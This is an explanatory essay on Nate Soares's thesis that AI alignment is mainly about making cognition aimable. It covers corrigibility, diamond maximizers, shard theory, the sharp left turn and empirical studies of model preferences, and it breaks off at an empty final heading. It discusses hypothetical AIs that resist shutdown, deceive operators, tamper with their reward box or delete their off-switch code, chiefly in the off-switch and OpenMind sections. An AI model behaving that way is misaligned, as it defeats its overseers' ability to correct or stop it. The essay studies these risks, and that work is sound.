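# Nate Soares's thesis that AI alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all

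## What Soares claims, and what he does not

AI alignment is the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act as intended. Nate Soares has worked on it for more than a decade at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. Outside the field he is best known for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and published in September 2025. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book's central claim is that creating superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. Soares also makes an older claim, that most of the difficulty of alignment lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, and comparatively little in deciding what to point it at.

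Suppose a company is about to build an AI far more capable than any person. Its engineers need to know how to direct the AI at a chosen target and keep it directed there as it grows and thinks about itself. A mind that can be directed this way is aimable. Somebody also has to decide what the target should be. The philosophers Michael T. Dale and Bradford Saad make the same distinction, between a technical problem and a normative one, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Some writers use "alignment" for the technical problem alone, and others use it for both. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* lists six different problems that people call the alignment problem, from preventing a takeover by AI agents to securing good long-term outcomes for society.

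### How the claim developed

An early form of the thesis appears in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the edited transcript of a talk that Soares gave at Google in 2017. He tests how well people understand a problem by asking whether they could solve it with an unlimited computer. Chess passes, because the computer could search the whole tree of possible games and work backwards from the wins. Strong but undirected optimization also passes, because a mathematical formalism called AIXI describes an agent that would powerfully steer the future towards some outcome. Directing a system at a particular goal in the physical world fails the test, however simple the goal. Soares said that even an unlimited computer would not let him build a smarter-than-human system that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, or one that maximizes the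 amount of diamond in the universe.

Soares therefore concluded that the press's worry about the wrong people building advanced AI first can wait, because well-meaning people could not get good results from it either. He also argued that thinking up attractive goals does not help developers who cannot direct a system's cognitive work toward any chosen goal.

In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares wrote that working out how to aim an AGI at all looks harder to him than working out where to aim it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual work.) Most of the post is about what he calls the sharp left turn, a predicted point at which an AI's capabilities extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not.

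The thesis is about how the difficulty of alignment is divided, and Soares insists that people misread him on how large the total is. He flatly denies finding alignment extraordinarily hard as a technical matter. He sees it as a normal case of mastering a scientific field, and his pessimism comes from his impression that almost nobody is working on the central parts. So a person could accept the thesis and still be optimistic about alignment, while someone who expects aiming to be easy could reject it and be pessimistic because they think people will choose terrible targets. Soares also says the hard parts are "much more technical than moral", which is a slightly different comparison. In a footnote he classes even the choice of target as more of a technical problem than a moral one.

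### The reading he rejects and the one he intends

On 30 January 2023 Soares, under his forum name So8res, posted a clarification titled *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all*. The copy on MIRI's site has a milder title, which attributes only a "large part" of alignment to aimability, though in the body he still writes of "the lion's share" of the problem. The post is about a page long. Soares opens by saying that he is clearing up a misunderstanding and that the post is "not intended as an argument for those points". It gives very few reasons to believe the thesis, which is not a fault given its purpose.

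Soares explicitly says he is not claiming that any practical AI will be cleanly organized internally around pursuing one objective. On that misunderstanding of his view, the AI will have a goal slot, a distinct and stable part of the mind that holds the objective the rest of the mind serves. Something will end up in that slot whatever the developers do, and the central challenge will be for them to put their own objective there instead of leaving the contents to chance.

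Soares claims that the earliest artificial minds, unless developers take care to build them differently, will each be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" in which no separate goal directs all the rest of the thinking. They will be piles of interconnected kludges, improvised mechanisms that work in the conditions where they arose and follow no overall design. What such a mind ends up doing will depend on the details of how it reflects on its motives and resolves the conflicts among them. Building a mind with even something close to a goal slot that stays stable under reflection and the other pressures of operation takes its own kind of mastery of cognition. Soares thinks developers are exceedingly unlikely to reach that mastery if they just try to work out how to build a mind, without favouring approaches that produce more legible and aimable ones.

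A reader could accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might agree that the first minds will be tangles, yet expect a tangle trained hard towards one end to settle on that end anyway. Someone else might agree that a stable goal slot takes deep understanding, but be more hopeful that developers will acquire it. The last claim is a forecast about a field that builds minds by whatever method works first, so it may not hold for a field that chooses its methods differently.

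The two readings differ on what would count as progress. If minds came with goal slots, a reliable way to write to them would be most of a solution. On the intended reading, there are no such slots. Soares illustrates this with the diamond maximizer problem, which is to describe an AI that definitely optimizes for the amount of diamond. People often propose a training scheme that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, which Soares describes as adding one more kludge to the pile.

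Soares suspects that two of his other beliefs caused the confusion. First, he thinks a full superintelligence will have ironed out many of its wrinkles and will be oriented around a particular goal, at least in its behaviour and probably in its architecture too. But by then "it's not letting you touch it", so developers can alter the mind freely only while it has no stable goal for them to set. Second, he thinks that once an AI can find actions that force the future into some narrow band, it will be reasonable to describe it as more or less pursuing an objective, even if it is still a mess inside and sorting itself out unpredictably. Both beliefs involve AIs with objectives, so listeners could easily have arrived at the picture with the clean slot. The 2017 talk may also have contributed, because in it Soares explained the problem using programs that search for actions that score well on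 a written objective function.

Commenters on the forum copy discussed what "oriented around a particular goal" commits Soares to. A reader, PabloAMC, pointed out that humans, the only general intelligences so far, stay uncertain about their goals, and asked why an AI would be different. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, answered with the example of an AI that makes watery stuff and then discovers that water comes in a light and a heavy form. It might switch back and forth between the two, undoing its own work, or decide that it prefers heavy water, or put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light. Bensinger understood Soares to mean only that sufficiently capable agents stop switching back and forth, because two factions inside one mind each gain by disabling the other or by striking a bargain and merging. The goal that a superintelligence settles on could therefore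 be a complicated compromise. This reading makes Soares's belief easier to accept, but it doesn't give developers any more control over the compromise.

### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky's strawberry problem is a thought experiment that almost entirely removes the question of which target to choose. An AI must place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Nobody needs a moral theory to ask for this. Soares explains that an AI must be very capable to copy a strawberry at the cellular level. If it does this rather than something else, its developers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, either it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by its operators, or it has a very fine grasp of what people mean by inaction. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and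 Important*, MIRI proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014, aiming for AIs that reliably cooperate with their programmers even before being perfectly aligned.

Making an AI finish a task and "then do nothing else" is harder than it sounds. In the talk that MIRI published, Soares uses the example of the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which must fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it picks its actions by expected score. Capping the score at 1 doesn't make the broom stop, because even when it is 99.9% confident that the cauldron is full, it can use spare resources to raise that probability slightly. For example, it fetches more water in case the cauldron leaks. An AI that was 99.9% sure its strawberries matched would have the same reason to carry on.

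An off switch brings troubles of its own. If the system gets one score for normal work and another for suspending itself, it has an incentive to influence whether the operators press the button, in whichever direction pays better. The obvious repair is to add a correction, θ, to the suspension score:

θ = (best expected score from normal work) − (best expected score from suspension)

Now the system expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by meddling. Soares reports that this fails too. The corrected system behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. It leaves the button alone, but it will approve an update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignore the button. These failures occur in an agent with a perfectly clean objective, which already has a goal slot. Developers whose system is a tangle of kludges would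 first have to create that slot.

Critics of the strawberry example argue that "make one thing, then stop" is an odd motive, because the habits of thought that produced the first pair of strawberries would tend to produce another. Even a well-aligned AI might fail the test, they say, since it would care about the people dying while it stood idle. They also argue that an AI that makes lots of dogs ought to be far easier to build, because humans already prove that an intelligence can come to care about dogs. Some propose a simpler test, in which a robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. A good reply is that this test avoids what makes alignment hard, because people can watch and check every step and the robot can be fairly stupid. The objection about dogs is more damaging. If the difficulty of aiming varies a great deal with the target, then how to aim and where to aim are not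 separate questions, and the strawberry example may exaggerate how hard aiming is in general. Defenders answer that copying strawberries resembles the limited, concrete jobs they would want a first powerful AI to do. That is a reason to care about the strawberry example, but it doesn't answer the objection about dogs.

### The chess objection

Simon Mendelsohn objected in a comment on the 2023 post that people can already point powerful cognition at some things pretty well, such as chess. He thought the hard part was pointing it at more useful things, such as answering hard questions honestly. He therefore considered "at anything at all" the wrong description of the problem, which he saw as pointing cognition at whatever we want.

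Another commenter replied that a chess program deals only with chess. Such a narrow system is easy to make, but it is very hard to make one that has knowledge of the whole world, can act in all sorts of situations, and still has only chess as its goal. According to *Chess bots do not have goals*, a chess bot does optimize for winning, or for something close to it, within the legal moves. Many different utility functions (rules that score outcomes) look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal moves. Only a few would still look that way in a system that could also bribe the opponent or seek out extra games, and training on chess has no mechanism for picking out those few.

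Soares had granted Mendelsohn's premise years earlier. In the 2017 talk he said that people do know how to use a powerful optimizer to mine bitcoin or prove theorems, where the target is mathematical. "Anything at all" is therefore too strong if taken literally. This leaves a narrower claim about general minds and targets in the physical world, which is fairly close to Mendelsohn's own version.

Chatbots are a harder case for Soares than chess. The host of the Clearer Thinking podcast suggested to him that systems like ChatGPT and Claude do roughly what users want the vast majority of the time and seem mainly to be trying to help. These systems know a great deal about the world, so the reply about narrowness does not apply to them. Soares also has to predict that this kind of alignment will not last through the sharp left turn.

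### Aimability and goalcraft

Later in 2023 Roko Mijic, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Roko, proposed separate words for the two questions. "Aimability" means creating AI systems that do what their creator, developer, owner or user intends, whether that is good or bad. "Goalcraft" means devising the goals that would lead to the best outcomes. Roko had run some Twitter polls in which people split about evenly on which of the two "alignment" means.

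Roko complains that nearly all technical work on alignment is about aimability, where a researcher can improve a metric and publish a paper, while goalcraft does not even have a name. He traces the neglect to Yudkowsky's decision, on an early mailing list, to discourage talk about what the world should look like after superintelligence, because people would waste their time arguing about politics. Roko thinks that decision was probably right then but is wrong now. Dale and Saad likewise find a fast-growing research programme on the technical problem and relatively little attention to the normative one. This is consistent with Soares's thesis, since the smaller of two problems can still be the more neglected. But Soares thinks the central technical problem is neglected too, because most current alignment research assumes it away. In his view, much of what Roko counts as work on aimability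 would not address the hard part of it.

Some readers objected that the field already had names for these ideas, "inner" and "outer" alignment. Outer alignment means that the objective developers write down, such as a reward function, matches what they want. Inner alignment means that the trained system robustly pursues that objective. One commenter suggested that these were aimability and goalcraft under older names, but withdrew the suggestion when another pointed out that outer alignment takes the developers' wishes as given. If a system finds a loophole in its reward function, outer alignment has failed, whether or not the developers wanted the right thing. The correction seems right, because inner and outer alignment both belong under Roko's aimability and neither covers goalcraft.

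Roko's word looks the same as the one in Soares's title but means something different. Roko's test is whether the system does what somebody intends. A chatbot passes while it is following its user's instructions, whatever is going on inside it. Soares is also asking whether the system has a stable aim at all, one that would survive the mind's growth and reflection on itself. The same chatbot could fail that test because it is only a collection of context-dependent habits. A superintelligence that had settled on its aim through reflection would have a very stable one, but it would fail Roko's test if nobody had chosen that aim. Even the usual account of inner alignment, which compares the objective in training with the objective inside the system, assumes that the system has an objective. Soares expects that, by default, the first minds people build will not have one.

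## Whether a tangled mind can be given a stable goal

A mind with no settled objective might still acquire the right one. Developers could train it hard towards some end and trust it to tidy itself up in that direction. Soares thinks this would fail. His reasons are spread over several posts and amount to an argument in four steps:

1. Training gives a mind many partial motives, each of which worked in some of the training situations.
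2. A capable enough mind will examine these motives and settle the conflicts among them.
3. How it settles them depends on details of its thinking that its developers neither chose nor understand.
4. So motives that look right during training do not fix what the mind ends up pursuing.

In a toy example with invented numbers, developers train a robot by putting a diamond at the end of every task. The robot picks up motives for diamond (strength 45), glittering things (30) and finishing tasks (25). These never conflict in training, because the robot finishes each task by reaching a diamond, and diamonds glitter. Later the robot becomes clever enough to run factories and has to choose between two plans. Only the diamond motive supports making dull industrial diamond forever, while the other two support making glittering glass in batches, finishing one job after another. The robot will make diamond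 if it obeys its strongest motive, but glass if it adds up the strengths behind each plan, because glass has 55 to diamond's 45. Both rules produce the same behaviour in every training task, so the developers could not have learned from watching the robot in training which one it would use.

Soares sees the same thing in people. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this about themselves might conclude that distant people matter as much as nearby ones, or that nearby people matter as little as distant ones. People also don't always side with their strongest feeling. A person may strongly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but side with the unease after thinking it over.

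### The diamond maximizer problem

MIRI posed the diamond maximizer problem to find out what one must know to build a mind with a definite goal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. His definition counts a carbon atom as diamond when it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and it scores a whole history of the universe by the total time carbon atoms spend in that state. The problem therefore excludes disputes about values and limits on computing power. The program must still keep its goal when it modifies itself or builds helpers, and recognize diamond under whatever laws of physics it discovers.

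In a 2015 post for MIRI, Soares explained why unlimited computation doesn't make the problem easy. The known brute-force method treats every program up to some size as a possible model of the world, keeps the models that match its observations, and picks the actions that they predict will score highest. This works if something outside the system supplies the score. Nothing in nature supplies a score for making diamond, so a system with that goal would have to find the carbon atoms inside its models, which are opaque programs with no labelled parts. Developers could add a box that issues scores, but then the highest-scoring plan is probably to break open the box and rig it. Even a system that could find the atoms would need to keep track of them after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

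Soares defended the unlimited-computer test with the history of chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfect chess with enough computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, took another 46 years. Someone without Shannon's concepts would probably not have been ready to start on a practical version.

### Turner's proposal and Soares's objections

In 2022 Alex Turner, a leading proponent of shard theory, described how ordinary training might produce an AI that cares about diamonds. Shard theory treats a trained mind as a collection of shards, which are learned influences on decisions that are active only in some contexts. A shard is close to what Soares calls a kludge, so Turner and Soares start from similar pictures of a trained mind, but they disagree about what happens when it reflects.

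Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a hypothetical large model that already has a concept of diamond from general data and from imitating people. Developers put it in control of a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. They also penalize it for approaching other objects, so that it doesn't learn to go towards anything shiny. Then they set harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each. The agent also develops shards for power, reward, games and human approval, but training strengthens the diamond shard most because every reward involves a diamond. Once the agent understands its own training, it protects its interest in diamonds from further change.

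Finally the shards reach a bargain, which Turner calls a values handshake. Suppose the agent tends to go and look at any diamonds nearby, even when a hundred others are available elsewhere for a limited time. If it collects the hundred first and looks at the nearby ones afterwards, it does better at both. By removing conflicts like this one, the agent develops stable preferences that give diamond a large weight. In the story the AI also kills everyone, which Turner allows because the exercise only tests whether developers can instil the goal they chose.

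Soares replied with three objections. The first was that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds produces one that steers towards diamonds and never learns to think. Tasks that do demand thought, he argued, will also reward things like understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and the AI will acquire goals about those. Turner answered that the mazes and chess games already demand thought, and agreed that the agent would develop other motives. Soares also expected the interest in diamonds to splinter into interests in glittering things, in stones cut a certain way and in being near diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace an interest in diamonds rather than exist alongside it. He accepted that the diamond shard might not form properly, and called this a primary way his story could go wrong, but he thought relatively simple changes to the training would plausibly fix it.

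In his last objection, the argument from reflection, Soares said that only some of the AI's motives would concern diamond, and that he saw nothing in the proposal to make the AI settle on diamond in particular. Turner replied that an agent which decides mainly by what leads to more diamonds will judge changes to itself the same way, so it will refuse to adopt values that ignore diamonds because it predicts they would lead to fewer.

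This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the word "mainly". In the toy case, if the diamond motive had a strength of 60 and the other two had 25 and 15, diamond would win under both rules. So Turner needs training to make the diamond motive dominant, and it must stay dominant when the AI thinks about its own values, which is very unlike solving a maze. One commenter expected the motives most closely tied to abstract planning, such as doing science or seeking power, to have the most influence on reflection, and anything like an urge to eat ice cream on sight to have little. Another suggested making the AI reflect during training and rewarding it for concluding in favour of diamonds. That could help with early reflection, but it is unclear how far the training would carry over to a much more capable mind. Turner himself lists how to stop other shards from removing the diamond shard as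 an open question.

The two also disagree about what counts as success. Soares pointed out that making a decent amount of diamond while spending lots of resources on other things doesn't solve the original problem. Turner had not been trying to solve it. He thinks a pure maximizer of one simple quantity is extremely hard to build and that MIRI should not have chosen it as a problem. In his view, imagining unlimited computation encourages people to think about exhaustive searches for the best-scoring plan, a design he considers basically impossible to align. He compared his own proposal to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which was good advice even though nobody could say how the resulting networks would work internally.

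Turner has also said that he would much prefer a guarantee that 10% of the reachable universe goes to his values to a 20% chance that all of it does. Someone with that preference can be content with an AI that has mixed motives if some of them are right. Soares answers that such a partial success would not teach anyone how to aim a mind at targets in general. Turner seems right that a good outcome doesn't require a pure maximizer. But Soares's thesis is about whether developers can reliably choose the target, and Turner's plan depends on how strong a motive is during reflection, which nobody knows how to measure in advance.

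### How much the argument can support

A commenter on Soares's 2023 post, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, accepted the picture of a tangled mind but was unsure what followed from it. He imagined an AI whose kludges disproportionately push towards some outcome X, and which then reflects and irons them out. He predicted that "maybe this AGI will wind up pursuing X, or maybe not, I dunno".

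Soares answered that it depends on the kind of pushing. If it came from naive training, he thought the AI would probably fail to optimize for X once it had sorted itself out. He and Byrnes disagreed less than it first seemed. Byrnes was also very pessimistic about naive training, and he was uncertain about the best plan he knew of, which used model-based reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to predict its world and uses the predictions to plan.

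Soares wrote of claims like this that "You can maybe get one nine here", meaning 90% confidence, and he doubted that anyone could get three, meaning 99.9%. His high confidence in disaster comes from there being many separate ways to fail, and the argument from reflection covers only part of his case. On its own, that argument leaves perhaps a 10% chance that a tangled AI sorts itself out as intended, which is far too low to rely on but also far too high to justify the near-certainty of doom that people associate with MIRI. Byrnes similarly counted himself an optimist on whether doom is at least 99% likely, and a pessimist on whether there is strong reason to believe that any given plan will work.

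Another reader suggested that if the AI prefers simple accounts of its own values, reflection might turn a pile of kludges that mostly favours diamond into a pure diamond maximizer. Otherwise, the reader thought, the AI would probably adopt more complicated values and still make a lot of diamond. Someone replied that developers can't simply choose whether the AI prefers simplicity. They would have to guess whether training had produced a kludge that favours simplicity and whether it would be active while the AI was reflecting.

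One commenter asked which of two kinds of goal slot Soares had in mind. The first holds a mind's current subgoal, such as "left foot forward", so that its parts can coordinate. The second sits at the top of the mind's control system and holds one permanent goal. The commenter expected AIs to have something like the first, because it is a natural way to organize flexible behaviour, but not the second while developers can still change the AI's goals. A chatbot that takes on whatever task its user sets has something like the first kind of slot, and developers can evidently write to it, but the diamond maximizer problem is about the second kind.

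It is also unclear why a mature mind must settle on one goal. Bensinger's argument about factions that strike a bargain, like Turner's handshake, explains only why a mind would stop undoing its own work, which it can do without devoting itself to a single project. Byrnes doubted that a stable superintelligence needs a particular goal even in its behaviour, and another commenter, in a later discussion, observed that people take up new projects without asking whether they fit the old ones. This is a fair objection to Soares's picture of the finished superintelligence, but it does little to help developers, because they have not aimed a mind that keeps taking up new projects.

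### Evidence from current models

Researchers can test the first step of the argument, that training produces many partial motives, on models that already exist. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They typically gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its errors into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. Their main measure is the share of error that comes from scatter:

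error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model scores 0 if it picks the same wrong answer every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more inconsistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable goal.

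A forum user, RobertM, disputed that conclusion in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). RobertM argued that, by the paper's measure, a model that almost never errs would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were scattered, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also noted that larger models in another family, Gemma 3, were more consistent on four of five groups of questions. Someone writing for the paper's team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. Another critic suggested that reasoning length has an effect because, on many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model is answering. The criticisms seem right about the larger claims. Giving different wrong answers to a physics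 question mostly shows the limits of a model's ability, so the study provides little evidence about motives and none about what a mind would do on reflecting.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences directly and found much more order. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted each outcome with an average utility μ and a spread σ, so that

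P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap in utility into a probability. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are. The fit improved with scale. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

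Many separate influences can add up to a consistent ranking, so this is weaker evidence against a tangle than it first appears. The team also found values that nobody had chosen, which fits Soares's view that developers don't control what they get. GPT-4o, for example, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But Mazeika and colleagues reported that they could rewrite a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and that the change carried over to new scenarios.

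A critic who reran parts of the experiment got unstable answers from GPT-4o mini, with the same prompt sometimes producing a 60% preference for a sum of money and sometimes a 90% preference for saving a life. The paper's first author replied that the model chose the life more than 95% of the time when he tried it, and that the team's results were reproducible. The critic also objected that the questions were about pieces of news. News that an American has recovered from malaria implies that someone in America caught it, which is a bad sign, so a model could prefer to hear of a recovery in Nigeria without valuing American lives less.

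Later studies support the finding that models choose consistently. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose among investments with perfect or near-perfect consistency. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Training objectives did not explain many of these preferences, such as a liking for tasks whose ideal answers resemble what the model writes when left to write freely.

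Consistent choices may not amount to a goal, however. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Blind judges compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. The work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since the work they produced when urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to what the prize would fund, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached. This is the best evidence here for the first step of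 Soares's argument. A preference that governs a model's choices in one setting can have no detectable influence in another, as one would expect if the model's motives depend on context.

Even a large battery of such tests could leave a developer unsure which of several overlapping goals a model has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a common definition, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its behaviour. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze fits the assumption that it wants cheese. But it may equally want this piece of cheese, or any food, or to own the cheese now and eat it later, and its behaviour in the maze fits all of these. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking for goals inside a network runs into the same difficulty, and they conclude that nobody can measure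 goal-directedness objectively. Soares's worry about diamond, glitter and nearness to diamonds is a case of this problem.

None of these studies let a model revise its own motives, so none directly tests what Soares predicts about reflection, but two findings come closest. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. Turner's reply relies on this kind of self-protection, although the models only stated a preference and did not resist anything. Mazeika also reported, in answering the critic, that when models reasoned before choosing, the rates at which they traded lives between countries moved much closer to one for one. So a model's apparent values can change with how much it reasons, as Soares would expect. Here they moved towards treating people equally, which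 is probably what the developers would have wanted.

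## Why Soares expects alignment to fail as capabilities grow

In *A central AI alignment problem*, his 2022 post about the sharp left turn, Soares argues that even if developers trained an AI to behave as they want in every test they could think of, it would still lose its aim once it became capable enough. He predicts that some team will eventually have an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the world more or less single-handedly. It probably won't need training in its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He expects the leap in its abilities to reveal that its alignment was shallow.

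Soares imagines a team called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulated worlds. The AIs readily pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from games, which the team counts as accepting shutdown. They don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral dilemmas as well as they answer other questions. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works in the new situations, but its training to accept shutdown does not. It starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives people where that helps.

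None of this requires recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and uses the extra intelligence to improve itself again. Soares says this is one way to take the "sharp left turn", but by the turn he means only that an AI's intelligence becomes general enough to be dangerous. Humans easily outstrip other animals even though they can't redesign their own minds.

The story supports his wider thesis because OpenMind easily chose sensible targets and its operators could state them in plain English, but they had no way to make an AI keep any of them.

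### Why skill would outlast aim

An AI trained to cure malaria and an AI trained to make diamond will both do better if they check their beliefs against evidence, notice when a plan is failing and save resources for later. Soares thinks many kinds of training teach these same lessons, because a simple logical structure underlies them, much as arithmetic underlies every problem about sharing out apples. He calls this an attractor well, meaning that AIs can start from many different places and still end up learning the same lessons.

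Becoming more capable doesn't determine what an AI aims for. Better reasoning helps an AI working on malaria as much as one making diamonds, so it doesn't move either towards the other's goal. Yudkowsky attributes this difference between beliefs and goals to feedback. An AI with a false belief will make wrong predictions, and events will expose the mistake. But if its goal matches the developers' wishes in every training case and departs from them elsewhere, nothing in the world will correct the goal.

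Soares also expects restraints that work on a weak AI to fail as it becomes more capable. An AI can't achieve much after someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay running. A simple AI trained to accept shutdown may never notice that this habit conflicts with its goals. A more capable one will notice, and Soares expects its reason to stay running to override the habit.

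The argument depends mostly on its last step. Even if nothing pulls an AI's objective towards the developers' choice, nothing in the earlier steps pushes it away, so an AI that had firmly acquired the right goal could keep it while learning to reason better. Soares therefore also needs his claim that training leaves a mind with a tangle of partial motives and no firm goal. His argument is also weaker if an AI can value accepting correction for its own sake, because it would then use its intelligence to protect its willingness to be corrected, along with its other goals.

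### The evolution analogy

Soares's central analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, including through relatives (inclusive genetic fitness). It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which for a long time produced roughly the behaviour that fitness required. Humans can reason about genetic fitness, as their ape ancestors could not, but they still use contraception and would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. Soares observes that clever people often want more accurate beliefs but aren't eager to swap their other pleasures for the pursuit of fitness.

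A commenter on the post replied that building AI will resemble evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit one of the differences. The human example therefore can't show which proposals will fail. Another commenter pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, while some AI designs separately learn how the world works, learn what to value, and make plans from the two. That commenter expected alignment to carry over better in such designs, though not nearly well enough to solve the problem. Soares grants that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee these difficulties and adjust how they train AI.

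Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training and proposes a different one. In it, a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She watches groups of people in Africa to adjust her design, and then she leaves. Ev represents a future programmer, a person's lifetime of learning represents an AI's training, and the 100,000 years represent a period in which AIs work things out without close supervision.

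When Ev comes back, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and they are exploring video-game worlds. Nobody bids their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, as people would if they wanted fitness for its own sake. Their brains have barely changed, but they have transformed their surroundings, and drives that once served Ev's purpose now serve it less well.

Byrnes attributes the transformation to a loop in which people come up with ideas, select the ones that make sense or survive testing, and build new ideas on those. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. An AI that ran this loop by itself would keep discovering options its developers had never thought of, so the developers could not have tested how its motives would respond to those options. For Byrnes, the sharp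 left turn is the change from AIs that can't learn in this open-ended way to AIs that can. This account is more definite than anything in Soares's post, and it explains why good behaviour in tests might not last.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think Ev should be fairly pleased, because humans haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may spread through the universe. Byrnes answers that it depends on what Ev wanted. If future people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on a preference that made no difference to her original design. The analogy therefore shows that a careful designer can be badly surprised, but it can't show how bad the surprise will be.

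### Whether alignment could spread further than skill

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue the reverse of Soares's claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could likewise apply them to things nobody can do yet, and it could ask when it was unsure.

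Byrnes thinks the two sides make different assumptions. If an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful, that motive can guide it through many new situations, as the optimists say. The pessimists doubt that the motive would stay robust while the AI repeatedly changed its ideas and its options. Supervision also matters because people who take part in every step can give feedback on each new option as it comes up, which is roughly how they use chatbots, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes expects developers to build AIs that run the loop unaided, and he is mostly pessimistic. But he considers it an open question whether an AI clever enough to rethink a technical problem must also rethink its own motives.

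The commenter who questioned the evolution analogy also asked why goal-pursuit should arrive together with scientific skill. Solving scientific problems and avoiding shutdown might have related logical structures, the commenter argued, but an AI could become superhuman at the first long before it was any good at the second. The commenter compared Soares's argument to someone before the industrial revolution mistakenly predicting that people who harness enormous amounts of energy will soon create enormous amounts of matter, because matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level. The premise is true, but making even a little matter takes a huge amount of energy.

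Soares's 2022 argument has a serious gap. He argues that ability can jump, since humans with machines suddenly beat every other animal at speed, altitude and carrying cargo, but this is little evidence about whether the pursuit of goals jumps at the same time. If scientific skill comes before goal pursuit, people could use AIs to work on alignment before those AIs resist correction.

It is also unclear how much warning there would be. A commenter on Byrnes's review expected capabilities to grow smoothly, so developers could fix the problems they found in each generation of models before building the next. Byrnes, who doesn't insist that the change will happen overnight, replied that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains. An AI that learns for itself could similarly become far more capable without anyone building a new model.

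### Whether strange motives are good enough

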